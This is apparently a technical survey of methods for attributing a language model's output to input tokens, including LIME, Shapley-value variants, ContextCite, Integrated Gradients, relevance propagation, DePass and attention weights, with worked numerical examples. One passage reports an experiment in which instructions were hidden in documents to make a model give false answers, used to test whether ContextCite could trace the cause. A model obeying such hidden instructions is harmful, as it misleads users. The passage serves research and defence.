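Kim and colleagues needed BERT to suggest replacements for another model's input. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, get them from the model they are explaining. For a prompt p and a response r, their probabilistic attribution score for prompt token i is

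Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p without token i) ]

"Without" means that the token is unknown, not that the prompt is shorter. The denominator is therefore an average over every token w in the vocabulary:

P(r | p without token i) = Σ_w P(r | p with w at position i) × B(w)

B(w) is the probability of w given the prompt tokens on both sides. A language model only gives the probability of a token given the tokens before it, but Bayes' rule supplies the rest:

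B(w) = P(w | before) × P(after | before, w) / Σ_v P(v | before) × P(after | before, v)

Here "before" and "after" are the prompt tokens on either side of the gap, and v also runs over the whole vocabulary. The model can calculate every term on the right-hand side by reading from left to right.

Suppose that the prompt is "not good", the response is "negative" and the vocabulary has only three possible words for the first position. With invented probabilities, the calculation for "not" is:

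| First word | P(word) | P("good" after it) | Product | B(word) | P("negative") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| very | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.10, and dividing each by this total gives B. "The" is the most common first word, but "very" is the most likely when the next word is "good". The average probability of "negative" is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.23, so the score for "not" is ln(0.90/0.23) = 1.36.

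A negative score means the response would be more likely, on average, if the token were unknown. In one prompt, a small Llama model split the heading "Passage" into two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score. The model gave a higher probability to "entence", which suggested the heading "Sentence", and its muddled answer became coherent with that heading.

A score near zero is harder to interpret. If the other tokens make a token almost certain, B is close to 1 for it, and the score is close to zero even if the response depends entirely on that token. Shilpika and colleagues therefore also calculate the entropy of B, which measures how uncertain the missing token is. When the score is near zero, low entropy means that the context already implies the token, while high entropy means that many tokens could stand there and the choice hardly affects the response.

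The main drawback is the amount of computation. For a prompt of 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the method has to evaluate 40 × 50,000 = 2 million altered prompts, while deleting each token in turn requires 40. Considering only the most likely replacements would reduce this number, but Shilpika and colleagues leave that to future work. The method also needs the probabilities of prompt tokens, which many commercial services don't provide. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on seven prompts and eight models, none larger than about 1.7 billion parameters. It did better than or about as well as five other methods in most comparisons, but seven prompts are too few to establish a general advantage.

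### Learning to fill any set of gaps

Conditional Shapley values require even more computation, because each coalition leaves out a different set of words. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 900 million ways to fill in just two missing words. Researchers therefore train a separate model to estimate the averages. Frye and colleagues offer one model that learns to generate realistic values for any missing features and another that learns to predict v(S) directly, which is more stable but less flexible. In *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024), Lu, Zeng and colleagues train a single model of the data for all coalitions, sample values for the missing features and average the outputs.

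Any error in such an estimator changes the scores. If it estimated only a 60% chance that "San" precedes "Francisco", the conditional value of "Francisco" alone would fall from 1 to 0.6. "San" would then score 0.7 and "Francisco" 0.3, even though the model being explained had not changed.

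## Computing scores by changing the text

Perturbation methods differ in which words they remove together and in how they combine the measurements. For "not good", with absent words simply deleted, there are only four texts to run. If v(S) is the log-odds of "positive" when only the words in S remain, the results are:

v(∅) = 0, v(good) = 2, v(not) = −0.5, v(not, good) = −1.5

All the methods below can work from these four numbers, yet their scores for "good" range from −1 to +2.

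### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one unit at a time from the full text N and records how much the target falls:

φᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

This takes n + 1 runs of the model for n units, one for the full text and one for each shortened version. "Good" scores −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1 and "not" scores −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. The scores add up to −4.5 rather than the full text's −1.5 because both include the −3 that comes from the two words appearing together.

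Each score still correctly measures the effect of deleting that word and nothing else. Deleting "good" would raise the log-odds by 1, and deleting "not" would raise them by 3.5.

Redundancy is the typical cause of failure. If either of the two signs in Delaunay's hospital note is enough for the label "immediate", both can score close to zero. A method has to remove both signs together to show that they matter.

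### LIME

LIME removes many words at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the procedure for text roughly as follows:

1. Choose at random how many words to keep, then which ones. Repeat this thousands of times.
2. Run the model on each altered text.
3. Give each altered text a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the target from which words are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

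The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where z is a list of ones and zeros for the words present and absent, D is the cosine distance between that list and a list of ones, and σ is a width that the user sets. The fit minimises the weighted squared error:

Σ π(z) × [v(z) − φ₀ − Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ]²

To keep the explanation short, LIME scores only K words. It selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many to exactly zero. It then refits the regression on the chosen words without the penalty. If a word occurs twice in a text, LIME treats both occurrences as one unit and removes them together.

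The weights can determine whether "good" counts for or against a positive verdict. Here are two fits to the four values of "not good", one with equal weights and one with LIME's weights at σ = 0.5. The cosine distance is undefined for an empty text, so the example sets it to 1. The full text has a weight of 1, each one-word text 0.71 and the empty text 0.02.

| Words kept | Actual log-odds | Fit with equal weights | Fit with closeness weights |
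|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.75 | 2.80 |
| good | 2 | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| not | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.57 |
| not good | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.45 |
| Score for "good" | | +0.5 | −0.88 |
| Score for "not" | | −2 | −3.38 |

With equal weights, the fit is off by 0.75 on each of the four texts, because a sum of two word scores cannot reproduce the pair's −3 and least squares spreads the error evenly. With closeness weights, the empty text has almost no effect on the fit, which matches the other three texts closely and gives scores near those of leave-one-out. Increasing σ enough changes the score of "good" from negative to positive, although the model has not changed.

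Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring the fit's error on the sampled texts and showing it to the user. For the equal-weight fit above, an error of 0.75 beside a score of 0.5 would be a clear warning. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns that the fitting procedure itself adds uncertainty.

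Computing time was a small problem for the classifiers of 2016. With 5,000 samples, LIME explained a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. But LIME's default number of samples is in the thousands even for short texts, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider potentially prohibitive for large language models.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing a group's earnings among its members. For a text, the members are its words or tokens, and the earnings are v(N) − v(∅), the model's output on the full text minus its output on an empty one. The method adds the words or tokens to an empty text one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages each one's effect over every possible order.

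| Order of adding the words | Effect of "good" | Effect of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| good, then not | 2 − 0 = 2 | −1.5 − 2 = −3.5 |
| not, then good | −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1 | −0.5 − 0 = −0.5 |
| Average | +0.5 | −2 |

The scores add up to −1.5, as they should. "Good" changes sign because leave-one-out measures only the effect of adding it last, which is −1, while the Shapley value also includes the effect of adding it first, which is +2. The Shapley value is the share of the difference between this text and an empty one that belongs to "good" if every order counts equally.

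Many orders put the same words before unit i, so the formula groups them by the coalition S that i joins:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every coalition S without i, and |S| is the number of units in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units of S come before i. Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

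- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two units with the same effect on every coalition get equal scores.
- Dummy: a unit that never changes the value gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: the scores for the sum of two targets are the sums of the scores for each target.

Lundberg and Lee restated the result for model explanations, using a property called consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the word's score must not fall. For example, raising the weight of "good" from 2 to 2.5 cannot lower its Shapley value.

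Chen and Guo (2026) note in *Shapley in Context* that, by linearity, the scores for a contrastive target (the difference between two classes) are the differences between the scores for each class. Anyone who has both sets of scores can compute the contrastive scores without running the model again.

Another example uses a real model, FinBERT, which rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. It gives 0.94 to a sentence reporting "strong earnings for this quarter". The baseline sentence, which omits "strong" and replaces "earnings" with "financial statement" and "quarter" with "year", gets −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to 0.98, the difference between the two scores.

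### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression produces exact Shapley values if its weights have a particular form, it covers all coalitions and it has no penalty on the coefficients. The weight of a coalition S, called the Shapley kernel, is

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For four words, a coalition of one or three words has a weight of 1/4 and a coalition of two words has 1/8. The empty and full texts have infinite weight, so the fit must match both exactly. In practice, software imposes these two conditions directly instead of using infinite numbers.

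For "not good", the conditions are φ₀ = 0 and φ_good + φ_not = −1.5. The two one-word texts have equal weight, so the fit minimises

(2 − φ_good)² + (−0.5 − φ_not)²

Replacing φ_not with −1.5 − φ_good gives (2 − φ_good)² + (1 + φ_good)², which is smallest at φ_good = 0.5, so "not" gets −2. These scores match the model's output exactly for the empty and full texts but are off by 1.5 for each one-word text. KernelSHAP's scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty texts, but they can still be poor predictions of its output on part of the text.

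The equal-weight fit produced the same two scores only because there are two words. If three words lower the log-odds by 3 when all are present and have no effect otherwise, each word's Shapley value is −1. An equal-weight fit to all eight coalitions instead gives each word −0.75, and these scores add up to −2.25 rather than −3. They are Banzhaf values, which average a unit's effect over all coalitions of the other units with equal weight. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that Banzhaf values generally do not add up to the difference being divided among the features, but often rank features much as Shapley values do.

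### The cost of exact scores and the error of sampled ones

Computing exact Shapley values for n units requires the value of all 2ⁿ coalitions. A program that doesn't store its results needs more runs, because the same coalition is used in the calculation for several units. For ten symptoms, Naudot and colleagues count 1,024 calls to a chatbot with stored answers and 10,240 without.

The time per call depends on how much the model writes. Delaunay limited KernelSHAP to 512 coalitions, enough to cover every combination of nine words. An explanation took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster decision models, which need only one pass. With Google's Gemma 4 8B, it took about 15 seconds when the model returned only the probabilities for one token, and 4 to 41 minutes when the model wrote a structured or reasoned answer.

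For longer texts, the method has to use a random sample of orders, so the scores depend on chance. If a program draws only one order for "not good", "good" scores either +2 or −1. The average of 100 independently drawn orders has a typical error of 0.15, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. A second run draws different orders and gives different scores, as in the repeated SHAP runs of Zafar and colleagues. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable but doesn't make them more accurate.

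### Sampling in pairs

*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) introduced one remedy, which is to measure each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the words it left out. An order and its reverse show why this helps. When "good" is added before "not", the pair's whole −3 is assigned to "not", and in the reverse order it is assigned to "good". Averaging the two orders divides the −3 equally and gives +0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not", with no sampling error.

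The same argument applies to every pair of words in a longer text, but not to groups of three. If three words lower the log-odds by 3 only when all are present, an order and its reverse give −1.5 each to the words that come first and last in the order and 0 to the middle one, when each should get −1. Averaging out this error takes more pairs of orders.

*Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on approximation methods, showed that paired KernelSHAP recovers exact scores when no interaction involves more than two features. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) then proved that, for any value function, paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features, without having to fit those terms.

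PolySHAP also fits terms for pairs or larger groups of words, then divides each group's coefficient equally among its members. For "not good", the fitted coefficients are 2 and −0.5 for the individual words and −3 for the pair. Each word gets half of the −3, which again gives scores of +0.5 and −2. Adding such terms made the estimates more accurate in the PolySHAP paper's experiments, but the regression needs more samples than it has coefficients. A 20-word text has 190 pairs, and a 600-word text has 179,700.

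Pairing does not help every method. *Adalina* (2026) studies a different family of estimators and derives a condition under which the extra call per sample is worthwhile. If the product of a coalition's value and its complement's value is not positive on average, pairing can increase the error.

### Grouping words and limiting coalitions

Another way to reduce the computation is to allow fewer coalitions. Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for members that come in groups, average only over orders that keep each group together. Each coalition therefore splits at most one group and includes all or none of every other group. For 20 words in five groups of four, this leaves 1,152 coalitions instead of 1,048,576.

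The grouping affects the scores. Suppose again that three words jointly lower the log-odds by 3, with two in one sentence and one in the next. With sentences as groups, the Owen values are −0.75, −0.75 and −1.5. The values in each sentence add up to −1.5, the score the sentence gets when sentences are the units. But the word in the second sentence gets twice the score of either of the others, even though all three have the same effect on the model.

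PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP package, applies this idea to a tree of nested token groups. It runs the model fewer times by leaving some groups undivided and giving every token in such a group the same score. When a heat map shows several words in one colour, PartitionSHAP may not have measured them separately. Monteiro Paes and colleagues could not find a paper that describes the method, so they had to work out from the software how the method handles models that return only text.

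Naudot and colleagues limit coalitions by position. They slide a window of w units along the text, calculate Shapley values inside it while keeping all the text outside it, and average each unit's scores over the windows that contain it. This takes about 2^w × (n − w + 1) model calls for a text of n units, or 144 for 20 words and a window of three. A window of one unit gives leave-one-out scores, and a window as long as the text gives the full Shapley calculation.

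A short window cannot divide an effect between distant words. In "not a particularly good film", no three-word window contains both "not" and "good". If the model gives these words the same weights as the small sentiment model does, and applies the −3 even when they are not adjacent, "not" scores −3.5 and "good" scores −1, as in leave-one-out.

### ContextCite and sparse regression

When a long input contains only a few parts that matter, a regression can find them with very few runs. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used this to trace a chatbot's statement back to sentences in the documents it had received. ContextCite keeps each sentence with a probability of one half, calculates the log-odds of the original statement given the shortened documents, and repeats this 32 or more times. Then it fits a linear model with the lasso:

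Σ [log-odds − b − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The weights wᵢ are the sentences' scores, b is a constant and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One of their examples has 98 sentences and uses only 32 altered contexts, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 99 runs. Ordinary regression could not determine 99 coefficients from 32 measurements, but the penalty favours solutions in which most sentences score zero.

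The method relies on few sentences being relevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this on news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles, using Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more, and they usually found only a few relevant sentences. In their tests with this model and the smaller Phi-3-mini, the method needed only 32 runs to match or beat leave-one-out and three other methods.

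They also hid instructions in the documents to make the model give a false or unwanted answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in more than 95% of cases. These attacks had already changed the answer, so the result shows that ContextCite can find the cause of a bad answer but doesn't show that it can screen documents in advance.

ContextCite handles some redundancy better than leave-one-out does. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and including either or both raises the log-odds of the answer by 4. Leave-one-out scores each sentence at 0. A linear fit to random halves of the context gives each sentence 2, apart from sampling error and the effect of the penalty, because the other sentence is missing half of the time.

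The regression does worse when an answer depends on many sentences together. If the answer requires five sentences, a random half of the context contains all five in only one of 32 runs on average, so the regression gets almost no data on their combined effect.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that caused a statement from sentences that support it, and ContextCite is designed to find only the causes. A sentence that the model misread should score high even if it contradicts the resulting statement. A supporting sentence can score low if the model had already learned its content, a problem that Trinh and colleagues studied.

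### TokenSHAP and SyntaxShap

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) adapts Shapley values to chatbots that return only text. It removes parts of the prompt and measures how similar each new answer is to the original by the words they share, giving more weight to rarer words. It tests every version of the prompt with one token missing, plus a random sample of other versions. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent.

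When every coalition is sampled, the difference between the averages is a Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value that the method's name suggests. With only the n required prompts, the difference ranks the tokens in the same order as leave-one-out. Horovicz and Goldshmidt report that adding a few random coalitions mostly introduced noise, and that accuracy improved only once they sampled about 40% of all coalitions. For a prompt of 20 tokens, that is about 420,000 calls to the model.

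The main test in the TokenSHAP paper inserted random words into prompts and checked whether they scored lower than the original words. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference, so about half of TokenSHAP's result could be chance. Naudot and colleagues later criticised TokenSHAP's sampling as unstable and noted that the paper does not examine which Shapley axioms still hold.

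*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses grammar to select coalitions, based on a parser's tree with the main word at the top. A coalition can include a word only if it includes every word from the levels above, and a word can join only coalitions with no words from lower levels. In "not good", "good" is at the top and "not" depends on it. "Good" can therefore join only the empty text, and scores +2. "Not" can join the empty text or "good", so its score is the average of −0.5 and −3.5, which is −2.

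The two scores add up to 0, although the log-odds are −1.5, and the score for "good" does not reflect the negation. Amara and colleagues accept that the sum rule no longer holds and argue that this does not make the explanations worse. On one of their faithfulness measures, SyntaxShap or its weighted version did best with Mistral 7B, but replacing one word at a time did better with the older GPT-2.

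### Guarantees that survive approximation

The approximations preserve different axioms. The table's entries hold if the model always returns the same value for the same coalition, which a program can enforce by storing each value. "Not exactly" means that sampling can make a particular set of scores violate the axiom.

| Method | Runs for 20 words | Scores add up | Equal effects, equal scores | No effect, zero score |
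|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 21 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average of 100 random orders | up to 1,902 | Yes | Not exactly | Yes |
| KernelSHAP with sampling | set by the user | Yes | Not exactly | Not exactly |
| Owen values, five groups of four | 1,152 | Yes | Only within a group | Yes |
| Sliding window of three | 144 | No | No | Yes |
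| SyntaxShap | depends on the tree | No | Only on the same level | Yes |
| LIME, ContextCite, TokenSHAP | set by the user | No | Not exactly | Not exactly |

A method preserves linearity when it calculates each score as a fixed weighted sum of the measured values and uses the same coalitions for both targets. KernelSHAP meets this condition, but the lasso does not, because changing the target can change which words it selects.

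A correct total is weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate. One random order for "not good" can give +2 and −3.5, which add up to the correct total of −1.5, but each score is 1.5 away from its Shapley value. Comparing scores from several runs is a better check on sampling error.

### Whether the axioms answer the user's question

Even an exact Shapley value may not be what the user wanted to know. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the axioms describe how to divide a total, not what people look for in an explanation. They single out linearity, which game theorists have described as "mathematically convenient". Without it, many other divisions are possible. For example, a rule that gives zero to unused words and divides the total equally among the rest satisfies the other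 three axioms, and would give −0.75 each to "not" and "good".

They also object to the averaging. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and each step in the Shapley calculation is such a comparison. For "good", the comparisons give +2 and −1, which average to +0.5, but adding or removing "good" never changes the log-odds by 0.5.

Averaging can even give a score of 0 to a word that affects the output. If the pair's weight were −4 instead of −3, "good" would raise the log-odds by 2 on its own and lower them by 2 after "not", so its Shapley value would be 0. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves more generally that exact Shapley values can be zero for features relevant to a prediction and non-zero for irrelevant ones, and predicts that they will therefore mislead decision makers.

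One reply is that, if the user chooses the baseline deliberately, the scores explain why the model gave this output rather than its output for one particular reference text. Kumar and colleagues themselves describe this reading, which comes from earlier work by Merrick and Taly. In the FinBERT example, the scores explain why the earnings report scored 0.98 higher than a neutral sentence, which an analyst might well want to know.

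Chen and Guo defend Shapley values by testing them against expectations from finance. They prove, for instance, that a word cannot get a negative score if substituting it for its baseline never lowers the output, whatever the other words are. This supports the positive score for "strong" if that word raises the log-odds in every context, but it doesn't determine the sign of the score for "good", which raises them in one context and lowers them in another.

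The reply works for users who want to divide the difference in output between two texts among their words, but not for users who want to know what to edit. Kumar and colleagues point out that even with a well-chosen baseline, a Shapley value averages the effects of many changes. A user deciding whether to delete "good" needs the leave-one-out score of −1, because that is the effect of the deletion. When only two or three words are in doubt, it may be better to list the value of every coalition, which takes four or eight runs, than to divide the total.

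## Computing scores from gradients, relevance propagation and attention

A perturbation method runs the model again for every altered text, whereas a gradient method runs it once on the original text and then works backwards through the calculation. This backward step computes the derivative of the target with respect to every token vector at once, so a long text needs no more runs than a short one.

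### Gradients and the "not good" model

The small sentiment model can be written as a formula in which g stands for "good" and n for "not":

f(g, n) = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn

Each variable is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The formula also accepts values in between, such as g = 0.5, which don't correspond to any actual text. Gradient methods depend on these in-between values.

The plain gradient consists of the derivatives ∂f/∂g = 2 − 3n and ∂f/∂n = −0.5 − 3g. For "not good", where both variables are 1, they are −1 and −3.5. A derivative measures sensitivity, which is not the same as contribution. For the one-word text "not", the derivative for g is also −1, although "good" does not occur in the text. Gradient times input corrects this by multiplying each derivative by the variable's own value:

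φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The absent "good" now scores 0, and the scores for "not good" remain −1 and −3.5. These equal the leave-one-out scores because f changes linearly when only one variable changes, so the slope times the distance to zero is exactly the effect of removing the word. In most neural networks, the output follows a curve between the word's value and zero, so this calculation only approximates the effect.

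The gradient can also be zero for words that matter. Suppose that either of two words, a and b, is enough evidence on its own, so that the target is min(1, a + b). When both are present, a + b is 2, and slightly reducing either one leaves the target at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, even though removing both words would lower the target from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

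φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For "not good" with a baseline of zero, both variables equal α along the path. The derivative for g is 2 − 3α, which averages 0.5, and the derivative for n is −0.5 − 3α, which averages −2. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to −1.5. Integrated Gradients satisfies this sum rule whenever the integral is exact.

Integrated Gradients scores and Shapley values can differ. For the target ab², the derivatives along the path are α² for a and 2α² for b, and integrating them gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3. Shapley values use only texts in which each word is fully present or fully absent. In those texts b² equals b, so ab² has the same Shapley values as ab, which are 1/2 for each word.

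| Target, with both words present | Gradient times input | Leave-one-out | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2g − 0.5n − 3gn | −1, −3.5 | −1, −3.5 | 0.5, −2 | 0.5, −2 |
| ab² | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(1, a + b) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a few points, which introduces an error. With 20 points at α = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, the scores for "not good" are 0.425 and −2.075, which add up to −1.65 instead of −1.5. Using the midpoint of each interval would remove the error in this example, and using more points generally reduces it. Users can check the approximation by comparing the total with the actual difference in the target.

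### From one number per dimension to one score per token

In a real model, each token is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so gradient times input gives that many products for each token. People usually combine them by taking their sum, mean or L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Here is an invented example with two dimensions.

| Token | Products | Sum | Mean | L2 norm |
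|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3, −4 | −1 | −0.5 | 5 |
| not | −1.5, −2 | −3.5 | −1.75 | 2.5 |

The L2 norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the target. It also reverses the ranking here, because 3 and −4 mostly cancel in the sum but not in the norm. The mean has the same sign and ranking as the sum, but only the sum preserves the total.

Despite this, the L2 norm did much better than the mean in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022). They trained two multilingual models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then explained the models' outputs for English sentences and their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They reasoned that a faithful method should give similar scores to words that translate each other. For gradient times input, the rank correlation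 between languages was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the L2 norm. For Integrated Gradients, it was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the L2 norm.

One of their comparisons casts doubt on this reading. A method that reports only the activations of one layer, ignoring the model's output, reached a correlation of 0.70 using the L2 norm. A high correlation can therefore arise because some kinds of words have large vectors in every language, whatever the model does with them.

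Zaman and Belinkov also conclude that gradient methods are usually more faithful than perturbation methods, since leave-one-out scored only 0.15 and sampled Shapley values 0.23. But perturbation scores have signs, so it is fairer to compare them with the mean versions of the gradient methods. In that comparison, gradient times input scored lower than both perturbation methods, and Integrated Gradients scored between the two.

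The sum is better when a reader needs to know which words counted against the output. The L2 norm is suitable for ranking tokens by sensitivity, but the result is not evidence for or against a label.

### A path through vectors that belong to no word

Integrated Gradients follows a path from a baseline, often a vector of zeros for every token, to the text being explained. The points in between do not correspond to real texts. Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along such a path in a Llama model. About 1% of the way along, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens. The researchers attribute this to "attention sinks", the tendency of transformers to direct a lot of attention to the earliest positions regardless of content. Further along, the highest gradients often belonged to function words like "and".

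The early gradients were large enough to dominate the average. In the example about a person's politics, Integrated Gradients gave so much weight to the opening tokens that "Columbia" no longer stood out as the reason for "liberal".

*DePass* gives an example in which the prompt lists a grape as purple and a banana as yellow, then asks for the colour of an apple. For the answer "red", Integrated Gradients put 98% of the score on the colon after "banana" and none on "apple". The paper promotes a rival method, but its example shows that the scores can be far from useful to a reader.

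One remedy, proposed in *Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021), is to replace the straight line with a series of points near the vectors of words in the vocabulary. The path from a mask token to "good", for example, would pass close to other words. This makes each vector more typical, but not the text as a whole, because all the tokens change together and a sequence of vectors that each resemble some word rarely forms a sentence.

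### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced for images in 2015, divides the output itself instead of measuring slopes. It starts with the target's value as the "relevance" of the output and hands it back layer by layer until it reaches the input. The basic rule gives each neuron i a share in proportion to what it contributed to the neurons j that it feeds:

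Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the value of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j. The shares for each j add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer, which is called the conservation rule.

Relevance propagation can be applied to "not good" only if the model is a network. The right log-odds for all four texts are given by a network with the output 2g − 0.5n − 3h, where g is 1 if "good" is present and 0 otherwise, and n is the same for "not". The hidden neuron h = max(0, g + n − 1) is 1 only when both words are present. For "not good", relevance propagation first splits the output of −1.5 into 2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −3 for h. It then passes the −3 from h back to that neuron's inputs.

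If only the two words can receive relevance, each gets −1.5, and the final scores are +0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not". If the constant −1 inside the neuron can also receive relevance, the contributions are 1, 1 and −1, and the relevance splits into −3, −3 and +3. "Good" then scores −1, "not" scores −3.5 and the constant scores +3. The scores sum to −1.5 in both cases, so conservation alone does not determine them. The first set matches Integrated Gradients, and the second matches gradient times input.

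The rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, their sum is 0.1 and their shares are 50 and −49. Practical versions add a small number to the denominator, which limits this problem but loses a little relevance.

The basic rule does not cover some operations in transformers, such as the multiplication of attention weights by vectors when both depend on the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) adds rules for these cases. It divides the relevance of a product equally between the two factors, uses a linear approximation for the softmax, and treats the scaling in normalisation layers as constant. The calculation takes about as long as computing one gradient, and the paper reports more faithful scores than other methods on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral.

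Dividing a product's score equally between its factors makes the scores depend on how a network arranges its arithmetic. For the target ab², a gets 1/4 and b gets 3/4 if the network multiplies a by b and then by b again, but each gets 1/2 if the network squares b first. The two networks return the same output for every input, and gradient methods would give them identical scores.

### DePass: splitting the forward pass

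DePass, a method from 2025, divides credit among the input tokens during the forward pass. It represents the vector at every position as a sum of components, one for each input token. At the start, the vector for "good" consists entirely of the component for "good". Each attention layer then mixes the vectors from different positions, and DePass mixes their components in the same proportions, keeping the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values from the ordinary run.

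The other half of each layer, the feed-forward network, is not linear, so DePass needs a rule for dividing each neuron's output among the components. It calculates how strongly each component activates the neuron and applies a softmax to these values to get each component's share. At the last layer, it takes the dot product of each component with the vector of the chosen output token. The resulting scores add up exactly to that token's logit.

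*DePass* gives the scores for two continuations of "The capital of France is":

| Continuation | "capital" | "France" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 8.94 | 5.06 | 3.12 |
| known | 6.00 | 1.80 | 4.82 |
| Difference | 2.94 | 3.26 | −1.70 |

"Capital" has the highest score for "Paris", but it also strongly supports "known". Subtracting the "known" row from the "Paris" row explains why the model preferred "Paris" to "known", and "France" has the highest score in the result. DePass needs only one decomposition for both rows, because the output token enters the calculation at the last step.

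The exact total depends on two choices. The first is to divide each neuron's output using a softmax. Masking the top-scoring 10% of tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 81% on average when DePass used the softmax, but by only 65% and 59% with two other ways of dividing the output. The softmax therefore did best of the three on this test, but it gives a share even to a component that contributes nothing. If three components push a neuron by 2, 0 and −1, they receive 84%, 11% and 4% of its output.

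Splitting a word into more components can also increase its total score. The three pieces of "Darrieux" score 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, which add up to 6.05, but the word scores only 4.12 when DePass treats it as one component from the start.

DePass's second choice is to keep attention weights fixed. Suppose a transformer produces the −3 in "not good" by using "not" to control how much attention falls on "good". With the weight fixed, "good" receives the entire −3, and the scores are −1 for "good" and −0.5 for "not". *AttnLRP* would divide the −3 equally, giving +0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not". DePass would mislead a reader here who wants to know which word reversed the verdict.

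The method helped to remove misleading text. *DePass* describes an experiment in which models answered factual questions after reading a false statement. The researchers traced an internal signal of untruthfulness back to the input tokens and masked the tokens that contributed most to it. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 61% without the false statement, 3% with it and 59% after masking. An earlier method, which masks the tokens where the signal appears instead of tracing it back, reached 16%. On another dataset, the earlier method did better with both Qwen2 models.

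### The dispute over attention weights

An attention layer replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can draw on. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like ready-made importance scores. Researchers also found that some attention heads, the parallel units of a layer, follow recognisable patterns. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) reviews studies in which particular heads linked grammatically related words.

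In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, trained on tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering. The weights' ranking of the words often agreed only weakly with the rankings from gradients and leave-one-out scores. Shuffling the weights among the words of a text often made little difference to the prediction. For many texts, they also found weights that were very different from the original ones but left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two very different sets of weights go with the same prediction, neither set can be said to explain it.

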